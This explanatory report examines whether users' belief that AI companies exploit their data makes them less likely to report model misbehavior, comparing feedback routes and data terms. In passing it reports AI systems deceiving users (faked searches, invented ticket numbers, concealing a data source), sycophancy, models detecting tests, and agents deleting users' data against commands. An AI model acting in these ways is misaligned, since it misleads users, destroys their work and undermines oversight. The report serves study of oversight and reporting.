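# Does perceived data exploitation make users less willing to report AI misbehavior?

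## How users report AI misbehavior and why developers need the reports

Developers such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude) test their AI models before release, but some failures appear only once the public uses them. Developers often learn of these failures because a user clicks a feedback button, fills in a form or complains in public. Reporting a failure to the developer usually means sharing the conversation in which it happened, which the developer may keep for years and use to train later models. Some users may see this as exploitation and decide not to report.

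### Misbehavior, reports and ratings

Misbehavior here means an output or action by an AI model already released to users that harms, deceives or disobeys the user, or that breaks the developer's stated rules. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, gives examples from real ChatGPT conversations. In one, ChatGPT kept promising to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it couldn't do such work, and the user waited for hours. In another, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but left unclear whether to delete whole rows. ChatGPT supplied code that deleted whole rows, with no confirmation step or backup, and the user later reported that all their data was gone.

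A report is a voluntary, deliberate message telling someone that a model misbehaved. This includes both a thumbs-down with a comment and a formal flaw report, which describes a fault in a structured way and in enough detail for the recipient to check it. A thumbs-down alone is harder to classify, because it may mean that the answer was dangerously false or only that it was too long. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, gave 13 eBay users a mock-up of a feedback tool and asked them to tell eBay about an imaginary problem with one of its AI features. Some of those whose problem was serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, at first passed over the thumbs because they took them for a vote, and looked in menus for a way to report. Thirteen customers of one shopping site are too few to show how common this confusion is, but some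 people with a serious problem don't see the most prominent button as the place to report it.

Developers also gather evidence of misbehavior without the user doing anything. OpenAI runs automated tools over prompts, answers and uploads to detect harmful content, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. In Sheahan's method, AI "judges" read past conversations, look for places where the user's mood worsens, and work out whether ChatGPT did something to cause it. Conversations with such a downturn were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Neither method counts as reporting, because the user doesn't decide to report anything and may not know that anything went wrong.

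### Where a report can go

The shortest way to report AI misbehavior is the feedback button, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down beside an answer. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, the user taps thumbs-down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and follows the prompts. The click sends the developer more than the offending answer. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows training on the entire conversation even if the user has opted out of training, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* gives a storage period of up to five years. Of 40 products with AI features that Frik and colleagues inspected, 8 had no feedback tool. Where a tool listed preset complaints, the list always included poor quality but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content.

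Separate report forms exist mainly for content that breaks the developer's rules or the law. On OpenAI's *Report Content* form, the user enters links to the material, adds any helpful information and states whether they think it is illegal. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* states that someone reporting a ChatGPT conversation shared by another person does not have to sign in. Forms can also have their own data terms. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* states that a person who files a report grants the company the right to use the reported input and output to improve its services.

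Users can also e-mail the company. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* gives an address for safety issues and asks for enough detail for staff to replicate the problem. Anthropic also lists an inbox for erroneous, biased or offensive answers. An e-mail takes more work than a click, but the user chooses which parts of the conversation to include.

Bug bounties pay outsiders who find flaws. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. In March 2026, OpenAI added a second bounty for safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities, and its safety and security bounty teams sort the submissions (OpenAI, 2026). To qualify, for example, an attack that uses text to hijack someone's AI agent must work at least half the time.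 Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules, are out of scope. A report from the owner of the deleted spreadsheet would, at best, be accepted as a case-by-case exception.

The remaining routes bypass the developer. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes the main outside collections: the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, and a monitor run by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, which scrapes news headlines. Both mostly hold news events involving any kind of AI system, so they are poorly suited to one person's bad experience with a chatbot. An organisation that uses an AI product can also collect reports. A hospital, for example, can gather its clinicians' complaints about software that writes up appointments. Anyone can also post on X or Reddit, showing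 as much of the conversation as they like.

The developer has the fullest information and can change the model, but it can also ignore reports, as Dai and colleagues point out. An outside body can't fix the model itself, though it may bring press or legal pressure. Reporting a failure somewhere else instead of to the developer is called displacement, and it is different from not reporting at all.

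### Why testing before release misses failures

Developers need these reporting routes because they can't find every failure before release. One obstacle is scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that a typical test set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If each query has a chance *p* of producing a certain failure, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent queries is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a failure that occurs once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of catching it, while a billion queries after release will produce about a thousand cases.

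Jones and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They sample many answers to each test query, estimate how likely each query is to produce the bad behavior, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries to a larger deployment. They used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the tester has to specify the behavior first, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, so the method can't forecast a failure that nobody has thought of.

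*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes three further problems that a bigger test set of the usual kind would not fix. Test suites cover too few of the ways people use a model. Their prompts are often deliberately hard or hostile, which makes them unlike ordinary use. Models can also often detect that they are being tested, which may change how they behave. When the OpenAI team had a model classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations from each type of traditional test and about 5% of the real conversations.

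Researchers take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, let the unreleased model write the next answer, and have an automated audit search the results for misbehavior. This method seriously challenges the idea that developers depend on users' reports. In a retrospective trial, the audit would have caught GPT-5.1's habit of using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Users who got the right sum would have had little reason to report this "calculator hacking".

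The method has gaps, including some where reports are most useful. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Forecasts can also be far off. The team predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. The replay stops after one new answer, so it can miss faults like the one in the Excel macro, which came to light only when the user ran the code and described the result. Both the replay of ChatGPT conversations and Sheahan's mood-reading judges use only conversations from people whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Users who distrust the company enough to switch that setting off are therefore missing from these substitutes for reporting too.

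Tests can also miss more mundane faults. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had become forgetful and less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes made between March 4 and April 16. One introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn once a session had been idle for an hour. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The company at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems. It credits the fixes to people who used the tool's feedback command or posted reproducible examples online. These faults affected quality and did not involve deception, but tests could miss a dangerous fault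 in the same way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of users exposing misbehavior involves GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI described the case briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025.

To update a model, OpenAI has it write answers to prompts, scores the answers with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favor agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency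 to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of honesty.

OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the sycophantic update. Its standard test results looked good, but none of the tests used to decide a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small number of users had tried the update in a trial and seemed to like it, and OpenAI went with the trial. Such trials rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Because OpenAI had also trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up clicks, the trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

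The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Complaints spread on X and Reddit. Dai and colleagues describe users showing ChatGPT endorsing flat-earth and conspiracy beliefs and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday, April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

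OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up", but neither account separates public posts from reports made inside ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues give the posts most of the credit for the rollback, and suggest that likes and reposts roughly showed how many people had the same problem. They also think OpenAI was lucky that sycophancy affected nearly everyone and often made for funny screenshots. Around the same time, Reddit users were describing relatives and partners who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. National magazines covered these cases, but OpenAI made no comparable public response. Dai and colleagues concede that this was partly because a rollback could not fix so complex a problem. Still, a failure that affects few people, or builds up slowly in private, is unlikely to go viral, and the developer may hear of it only if someone affected reports it.

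The episode also shows that a thumbs-down has two uses. It is a warning, since it usually means that something went wrong, and it is also training data. In April 2025, thumbs data helped produce the fault that users then had to complain about in words. Users can't choose between the two uses, so a ChatGPT user who wants to warn OpenAI without training its models has to find another route or keep quiet.

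### The question

Perceived data exploitation is a user's belief that a company takes or uses their data for its own gain beyond what they fairly agreed to, whether or not the belief is true. In this report, the reporting rate is the share of noticed failures that users report to the developer.

How much a lower reporting rate would matter depends on the failure. If half of the people who complained about GPT-4o had stayed silent, OpenAI would probably still have heard about the problem within days. But a failure that occurs once in 10 million queries would occur only 100 times a day on a service that handles a billion queries daily. If users noticed every case and reported one in a hundred, the developer would receive one report a day. Halving the reporting rate would leave one every two days, mixed in with other complaints. The loss would be worse if the missing reports came mainly from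 conversations about health, money or family, which people may be least willing to share.

The question is therefore whether believing that a company is exploiting their data makes users less likely to tell the developer about failures they notice and, if so, how much the reporting rate falls and for which failures.

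## What counts as perceived data exploitation, and what a report hands over

Users who feel exploited believe that the company takes more data than they meant to give, that it gains from the data without giving a fair return, and that they had no real choice. Many people feel uneasy about AI and privacy, but much of that unease does not involve all three beliefs.

### The three parts of the belief

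People can hold one of these beliefs without the others, and then "exploitation" is usually the wrong word. Someone who donates their medical records to research gets nothing back, but chose to give them. A shopper in a loyalty scheme may think the discounts are a fair return for a record of every purchase. A tax office gives people no choice about what they disclose, but it doesn't collect the data for profit.

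When a user reports one answer, the company can easily take more data than the user meant to give, because the data terms cover the whole conversation.

Whether the return is fair depends on the user's judgment. OpenAI argues that training on conversations makes its models safer, more accurate and better at the user's specific problems, and someone who wants a fault fixed may consider that a fair return. OpenAI also gives eligible organisations that share their traffic free daily use of its models, according to its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, but it doesn't offer this to ordinary ChatGPT users who click thumbs-down.

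People do seem to care what they get in return for their data. *Trust in AI Surges as Consumers Take a More Transactional View*, a press release from ARF, an advertising-research body, reports that nearly 60% of 1,245 US consumers surveyed would share data in exchange for personalized shopping recommendations. But *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes a survey in which 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, and $200 in value was not enough to buy an AI agent unrestricted access to their data. Unrestricted access is far more than one conversation, so the $200 figure can't be used as the price of a report.

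Choice is also a matter of degree. A setting may exist but be hard to find, or its label may steer the user. OpenAI calls its training switch "Improve the model for everyone". *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), a law professor's comparison of five chatbots' terms in early 2026, cites the criticism that this wording appeals to guilt instead of explaining what happens to the data. The feedback button leaves even less choice, since clicking it overrides the switch.

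### Privacy worry, distrust and dislike of AI

General privacy worry is much broader than perceived exploitation. In February 2026, 71% of US adults thought the increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026). Someone may give that answer because they fear hackers, fraudsters or the government, without objecting to what OpenAI or Google does with their chats. Better security would reassure that person, but not a user who objects to the company's own use of the data.

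Distrust of a developer's competence is also different from perceived exploitation. A user who thinks the developer is honest but unable to fix a fault may see reporting as futile, meaning that it will change nothing. A user can also think a developer is very competent and still believe that it exploits them.

Dislike of AI is different from worry about privacy, though the two are easy to confuse. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. But the two groups were almost equally likely to expect harm to personal privacy and data security, at 68% of non-users and 69% of heavy users. Many people who use AI almost every day evidently like it well enough but still expect it to harm their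 privacy. A study that measures only "trust in AI" or "privacy concern" can therefore miss perceived exploitation, or find it where it doesn't exist.

### Four test cases

If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs-down on one bad answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. If the user finds out and resents it, all three parts of the definition can apply: they meant to share less, they see no fair return, and they had already opted out. But if they find out only after clicking, their belief that they were exploited can affect only later reports.

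Another user knows the same rule and approves of it because they want later models to learn from the failure. OpenAI gets the same data, but this user doesn't feel exploited and may be more eager to report. So we can't tell from the terms alone how many people feel exploited.

Suppose instead that the user never learns of the rule. The company may still be exploiting them, but the user doesn't believe it is, so perceived exploitation can't be what keeps them from reporting.

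Finally, a user may believe that a company trains on their reports when it doesn't. This counts as perceived exploitation, because a false belief can deter reporting as much as a true one. The blog post *Assume that “How is Claude doing this session?” is a privacy loophole* gives an example. Its author, who has opted out of training, suspected that typing a single digit in response to Claude Code's occasional request to rate a session might give Anthropic the whole session for five years. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, *Data usage*, states that answering records only the rating.

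The same author never clicks the thumbs in ChatGPT because of OpenAI's rule about training on the associated conversation. This may be a second mistake, because the author pays extra for a business account, and OpenAI lists the rule under its services for individuals and doesn't train on business users' data by default. The author also wonders whether typing "Good job" counts as feedback. One blogger's experience can't show how common such fears are, but this blogger reads privacy terms closely, pays for more privacy and still can't tell what a click lets OpenAI use.

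### What the current terms allow

A chatbot's developer usually has the conversation on its servers already, so a user who reports it is mostly giving the developer permission to keep it for longer, have staff read it and train on it. OpenAI and Anthropic set out their terms in their help pages and documentation, and Google sets out its terms in the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

| Way of reporting | What it covers | How long the developer may keep it | May the developer train on it? |
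|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT feedback button | The entire conversation | No period given in the training terms | Yes, even after an opt-out |
| Claude feedback button | The entire conversation, with its content, custom styles and preferences | Up to 5 years | Yes |
| Gemini feedback with "Keep Activity" off | The feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, with uploads and data from connected apps | Up to 3 years | Yes |
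| Claude Code feedback command | The full conversation history, including code | 5 years | Yes, at least for business accounts |
| Claude Code transcript shared after a session rating | The transcript and the raw session log, including code | Up to 6 months | No |

How much privacy a user gives up by reporting depends on their settings, and users with the most protective settings give up the most. Claude users who leave training on have already agreed to training and five years of storage, so a thumbs-down adds little. For those who have switched training off, the storage limit is normally 30 days, but a thumbs-down can extend it to five years. Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting controls whether Google saves chats and uses them to improve its AI. With the setting off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them, unless the user submits feedback.

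Gemini's 24-hour rule is unusually broad because, as worded, it can cover chats unrelated to the complaint. Someone who asks about a rash in the morning and reports a wrong train time in the evening may hand over both chats. Anthropic's policy is narrower. It does not combine feedback with the user's other conversations, and it leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copied it into the chat.

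Anthropic removes the user ID before it uses the feedback, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. This offers some protection, but the details in a conversation about a divorce or an illness may still identify the user. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, but it doesn't promise to remove all of it.

Christakis found that a thumbs click can also override the opt-out in Grok, xAI's chatbot. He lists not submitting feedback among the steps for Gemini users who want the strictest privacy. A user who follows that advice has a sensible reason for staying silent, but the developer still loses the report.

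When users send bug reports from coding agents, the AI tools that write and run software, the conversation may also contain code that belongs to their employer. Claude Code's feedback command sends that code to Anthropic and can also open a public issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss faults. In the session survey, the user gives a rating, and Claude Code may then ask separately whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user agrees, the software removes recognizable passwords for online services but not the source code, and Anthropic may not train on what it receives. According to OpenAI's *Codex Telemetry* (2026), the company's coding agent, Codex, sends feedback only after the user confirms, and attaches the session's logs only if the user opts in.

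Business customers get stronger protection, but feedback can be an exception here too. Anthropic does not train on their conversations by default, but it may do so when someone reports a bug or clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. An organisation's owner can switch these buttons off for all members, which stops employees from using them whatever they believe about Anthropic. In Gemini Notebook, Google's tool for working with uploaded documents, human reviewers do not read the content of work and education users even when those users give feedback, according to Google's *What happens when you send feedback*.

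### New grounds for suspicion since 2025

Until 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats unless the user submitted feedback. In August 2025 it announced new consumer terms that turn training on by default for its Free, Pro and Max plans. Existing users saw the new switch, "Help improve Claude", in a notice that they had to accept by September 28. Leaving the switch on also extended storage from 30 days to five years, although users can still delete conversations themselves.

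The change fits the definition only in part. Anthropic asked for much more data than before and tied longer storage to training, so users had to accept both or refuse both. But Christakis found no stated loss of features for those who refused. Users who noticed the switch had a real choice, though those who clicked through the notice to get back to work might later feel tricked. The blogger who distrusted the session rating cites the new policy and the way Anthropic introduced it as reasons for suspicion.

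Advertising gives users a different reason to think that companies profit from their chats. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for logged-in US adults on its Free and Go plans. Ad personalization is on by default, and if the user also has ChatGPT's memory switched on, the system uses past chats to choose ads. Google states that it does not use Gemini chats for advertising and promises to tell users clearly if that changes. Christakis describes no link between feedback and ads, but a user who sees an ad related to last week's conversation may assume that feedback is used for ads too.

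Outside events can also weaken a company's promises to delete data. OpenAI's help page carries a warning that "recent legal developments" may affect how long it keeps data from certain services. A user who reads that has reason to suspect that a short storage period could be extended.

### How common the belief is

Only 15% of Americans aged 16 and over trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, according to a YouGov survey of 51,993 people published by Anthropic (2026). This was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, which was conducted in November and December 2025. The federal government was at 20% and independent experts at 43%. The result is easier to believe because it is unfavorable to Anthropic, which paid for the survey. But the question was about AI decisions in general, so respondents could have answered no because they thought the companies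 were reckless rather than greedy.

A Verasight poll came closer to asking about greed. In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of 1,690 US adults thought the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry were "primarily designed to benefit the companies". Another 15% thought the companies were motivated equally by self-interest and the public interest, 9% thought the proposals mainly protected the public, and 33% were unsure. People this suspicious of the companies' proposals probably wouldn't trust them much more with data, but the question did not cover data.

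In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults, which Christakis cites, 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health-related information, and fewer than 29% accepted its use for training. These answers show what people would object to, but not how many think companies are doing it.

Some evidence points in the other direction. The ARF survey recorded a 16-point rise in trust in AI during 2025, the largest for any institution it covered. But that figure is for trust in AI in general, and people can come to trust a chatbot's answers without trusting the company behind it.

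None of these polls measures perceived exploitation as defined here or covers feedback. According to Christakis, no large, nationally representative study has directly measured what users believe happens to their chats after they press "send". Suspicion of AI companies is clearly common, but nobody knows how many users are also suspicious of the feedback button.

### Why ignorance limits the effect

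Many users don't know enough about the terms to object to them. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 and analyzed answers from 906 who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these 906, 53.8% did not know their data could be used to improve a model, 35.8% knew, and 10.5% did not believe it was. Only 14.1% knew they could opt out of training.

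Even people who use the privacy settings may misunderstand them. A survey by Malki and colleagues, summarized in *Beyond PII* (2025), found that users made little use of chatbots' privacy controls and that many were wrong about what opting out of training or deleting data would do.

Users' ignorance of training could limit how many reports a developer loses. If *s* is the share of all reports that would normally come from users who feel exploited, and *d* is the fraction by which that belief cuts their reporting, the developer loses a share $s \times d$ of its reports. Suppose the 35.8% who knew about training would normally send 35.8% of the reports. If all of them felt exploited and reported half as often as a result, the developer would lose about 18% of its reports. If only a third of them felt exploited, it would lose about 6%.

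The loss could be larger if informed users also report most often, which seems plausible for programmers and other heavy users. If informed users normally sent 60% of the reports, and all of them felt exploited and halved their reporting, the developer would lose 30% of its reports.

In 2024, a click probably overrode the privacy settings of only a small group, since people rarely opt out of something unless they know they can. That group may have grown since Anthropic's 2025 notice showed the training switch to every existing Claude consumer user, though ChatGPT was by far the most common chatbot in the UK sample.

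Ignorance of the terms is also a weaker barrier to perceiving exploitation than the survey figures suggest. People who have never read the terms can still suspect that their data is being misused, and the blogger had read them and still feared the session rating. Users may also learn about training while they are reporting. A feedback form pictured on OpenAI's help page carries a notice that the company may use the current chat to train its models, so someone who didn't know this when they decided to complain may find out just before they press "submit".

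## The argument that perceived exploitation suppresses reports

People who feel exploited by a company may stop doing it favors, and a report is a kind of favor. But this leaves failures unfixed for longer only if five things are true:

1. Many users believe that the developer exploits their data.
2. The belief comes to mind when they notice a failure and could report it.
3. It lowers their willingness to report by more than their anger at the company raises it.
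4. The reports they withhold don't reach the developer another way.
5. Those reports would have led to a faster fix.

The argument fails if any one of these premises is false, and each faces a serious objection.

### A rule for when users report

A simple rule shows how the belief could change a user's decision. The user reports a failure if

$$pB + E > C + D + R$$

Here *p* is the chance that the report leads to a fix, *B* is what a fix is worth to the user, and *E* is the satisfaction of speaking up, whatever the outcome. On the other side, *C* is the effort of reporting, *D* is the loss the user perceives in handing over the data, and *R* is the risk of punishment, such as a ban for something else in the conversation.

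If *p* = 0.1, *B* = 20, *E* = 1, *C* = 1 and *R* = 0, in arbitrary units, the left side is 3 and the right side is 1 + *D*. A user with *D* = 1 will report, because 3 is more than 2, but a user with *D* = 3 will not, because 3 is less than 4. Both saw the same failure and face the same data terms, but the second user minds the terms more.

The belief changes the decision only for people near the tipping point, which is *D* = 2 here. If the fault destroyed a month of work and a fix is worth 200 to the user, the left side rises to 21 and the user still reports at a *D* of 3. If a fix is worth only 2, the user won't report even at *D* = 1. So perceived exploitation should mostly suppress reports of middling importance, unless the conversation is so private that *D* is large enough to suppress important ones too. Making reporting easier may not be enough to get these users to report. If *C* falls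 from 1 to 0.1, the user with a *D* of 3 still stays silent, because the left side is 3 and *C* + *D* is 3.1.

Perceived exploitation can also lower *p*. A user may suspect that the company asks for feedback to collect data and won't fix anything. If *p* falls to 0.04, the left side is 1.8 and the user stays silent even at *D* = 1. The developer can't tell this user from one who objects to handing over the conversation, but the remedies differ. A promise not to train on reports would lower *D* but might not raise *p*.

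Anger has the opposite effect because it raises *E*. If the satisfaction of telling the company off rises from 1 to 3, the left side becomes 5, and the user with a *D* of 3 reports after all.

*E* probably matters more than it does with these numbers. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so the chance that one click changes the model is tiny. If that chance is one in 10,000, a fix has to be worth 10,000 for *pB* to reach 1. Voting raises the same problem, and political scientists often answer that people vote out of duty or to express themselves. If most reports likewise come from goodwill, a company that loses its users' goodwill could lose many reports, even from people who have nothing private in their chats.

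Users don't do this calculation before clicking thumbs-down, but the rule is useful because it separates several effects that a survey question about "trust" would combine.

### Whether the belief comes to mind in time

The evidence that users feel their data is exploited is indirect, because the polls show widespread suspicion of AI companies but don't cover exploitation. One objection is that the people who feel exploited have mostly stopped using chatbots, or never started, and so have nothing to report. In the Annenberg survey, heavy AI users were about as likely as non-users to expect harm to privacy, but this is only weak evidence against the objection, because the angriest users may still have left.

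Even users who feel exploited may not think about it when they have a problem to report. Someone who gets a wrong formula from a chatbot at work is thinking about the spreadsheet. A thumbs-down takes a second, and irritation is enough to prompt it. People can give a pollster a firm opinion about data use and never think of it while they type. For an ordinary thumbs-down, the weakest step in the argument is probably the assumption that users have exploitation in mind when they decide whether to report.

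The step is stronger for reports that take longer. Someone who e-mails the developer has to decide which parts of the conversation to include, and someone who fills in a form may see a notice about training. A user who rereads a chat about their marriage before sending it may well wonder who else will read it. The belief can also sometimes affect reporting without coming to mind each time. The blogger who never clicks the thumbs buttons in ChatGPT made that decision once and now follows it as a rule.

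If this is right, perceived exploitation reduces detailed reports more than it reduces clicks. That would be bad for developers, because staff need detailed reports to reproduce a fault. A developer that counted only thumbs-down clicks might not notice the loss.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Perceived exploitation would reduce reports overall if it discouraged more of them than the resulting anger provoked. Whether it does depends on how people respond when an organisation lets them down. The economist Albert Hirschman set out the best-known theory of such responses in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Dissatisfied customers can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of improving things (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and readier to complain first. People who can easily leave have less reason to put effort into complaining.

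One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which served its customers badly even though trucks competed with it for freight. The customers who minded most switched to trucks, so the railway lost its most demanding critics. Losing their business didn't force it to improve either, because the state covered its losses.

On this theory, perceived exploitation suppresses reports by weakening loyalty. A ChatGPT user who feels cheated can easily switch to Claude or Gemini, and OpenAI then loses someone who might have reported ChatGPT's faults. The users who leave may also be the ones who write the best reports, if people who read data terms closely also check answers closely. Others keep using ChatGPT but no longer tell OpenAI when an answer is wrong. Later researchers called this response neglect and added it to Hirschman's list.

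The theory also leads to the main objection, which is that people who feel exploited have a grievance and so are likely to complain. Someone who already resents OpenAI may be glad to report its model for lying, while a loyal user might let the same lie pass.

But anger about data may lead users to complain about data use rather than report misbehavior. They may demand that the company delete a chat or change its training policy, which doesn't help anyone find a fault in the model. The two kinds of complaint overlap only when the misbehavior itself involves personal data. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes one such case, which a user posted on X. Gemini had drawn on stored details of the user's experience with a programming tool. When the user asked how it knew, it answered that it had made a logical inference, but its visible reasoning contained a plan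 to conceal the source.

The feedback button is also a poor outlet for anger, because nobody else sees the click and it may improve the product of a company the user resents. A public post gives the user an audience and may embarrass the company. So even if anger increases complaints overall, many of the extra ones may go to X or Reddit. The effect on the developer then depends on how well it can learn from public posts.

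### Complaints that go to social media

The Loss of Control Observatory, which collects AI failures that users post on X, offers the best evidence of how much public posts can reveal. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane and colleagues built the prototype to look for scheming, which they define as an AI covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of its developers or deployers. They also counted behavior that met only one part of this definition, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

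The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from X between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. Each post mentioned AI along with a word for scheming or a reaction such as shock or fear, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly unrelated to scheming, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text in the screenshots and scored the evidence in each post from 0 to 9. To score 5, a post had to include a transcript or screenshot of behavior more plausibly explained by scheming, or something close to it, than by an ordinary mistake. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers counted 698 separate incidents in the 895 posts that scored 5 or more.

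In one incident, an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's e-mails while ignoring repeated commands to stop. In another, Google's coding tool Antigravity responded to an instruction to clear a cache by erasing the user's whole D: drive, including years of photographs.

The scoring seems reasonably reliable. On 52 test posts, Opus agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 versus 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But 516 of the 698 incidents got the minimum score of 5, which means the evidence was partial, the behavior was fairly minor, or the post was not fully credible.

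The monthly count of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so a general increase in complaining can't explain the whole rise. The researchers suggest it may be due to more capable models, wider use of agents and changes in what people choose to post.

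The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and had identified 1,664 by August 9, according to 新浪网's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The 30 days to August 7 averaged 11.3 incidents a day, just above the March peak of 10.5. June had averaged about 5.3, so much of the July jump was a return to March's level. These swings do not necessarily reflect changes in how the models behave. The Observatory stresses that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to speak publicly, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026).

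These posts are a serious problem for the argument that perceived exploitation leaves developers uninformed. Many people publish evidence of misbehavior, and developers sometimes act on it. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update after a wave of public complaints. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention a user's post on X about Replit's coding agent that drew wide attention and forced the company to update the agent.

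However, public posts miss many of the failures that developers most need to hear about, including dull ones. Dai and colleagues describe an AI tool for writing up medical appointments that makes errors when patients must take their medications on a schedule. Such an error could hurt someone, but few people would share a screenshot of it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect their data to favor incidents dramatic enough to prompt a post and users technical enough to recognise what they saw. Technology professionals are also overrepresented among X users, so the data probably include too many incidents with coding agents and too few with chatbots in health care or education.

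Users are even less likely to post about failures that involve private information. Someone who doesn't want OpenAI's staff to read about their illness is unlikely to describe it on X, and programmers often can't post a transcript because it contains their employer's code. A rare failure may be posted once and attract no attention because no other user recognises the problem.

A post that does reach the developer usually contains less than a private report. A screenshot shows part of a conversation, while a thumbs-down sends all of it. If the user has cropped the picture and doesn't answer questions, the developer may be unable to find the conversation on its servers and see what led to the failure. Links to shared chats show far more, and the researchers value them because users can't doctor them, but sharing a link also makes the conversation public.

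The outside databases don't fill these gaps. The AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found. The OECD's monitor covers more than 300 of the July incidents in one entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), because it summarises a news article about them.

Some users may also fail to report misbehavior because they believe they already have. In one of the Observatory's cases, a user submitted edits to Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's chatbot Grok. For months Grok gave the user invented ticket numbers and claimed to have access to review queues and channels to human staff that it did not have. A user in that position has no reason to complain elsewhere until they discover the deception.

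So displacement is possible, but the Observatory's figures don't show that distrust causes it. The researchers think people post to check whether a behavior is unusual, to document a problem with a tool they use at work, or to warn others. They inferred these motives without asking the posters, and none of the motives involves the developer's data terms. Some posters may also have clicked thumbs-down, in which case their reports weren't displaced. To link the posts to distrust, a study would have to follow the same users through a change in data terms, such as Anthropic's in August 2025, and find that they reported less to the developer and posted more.

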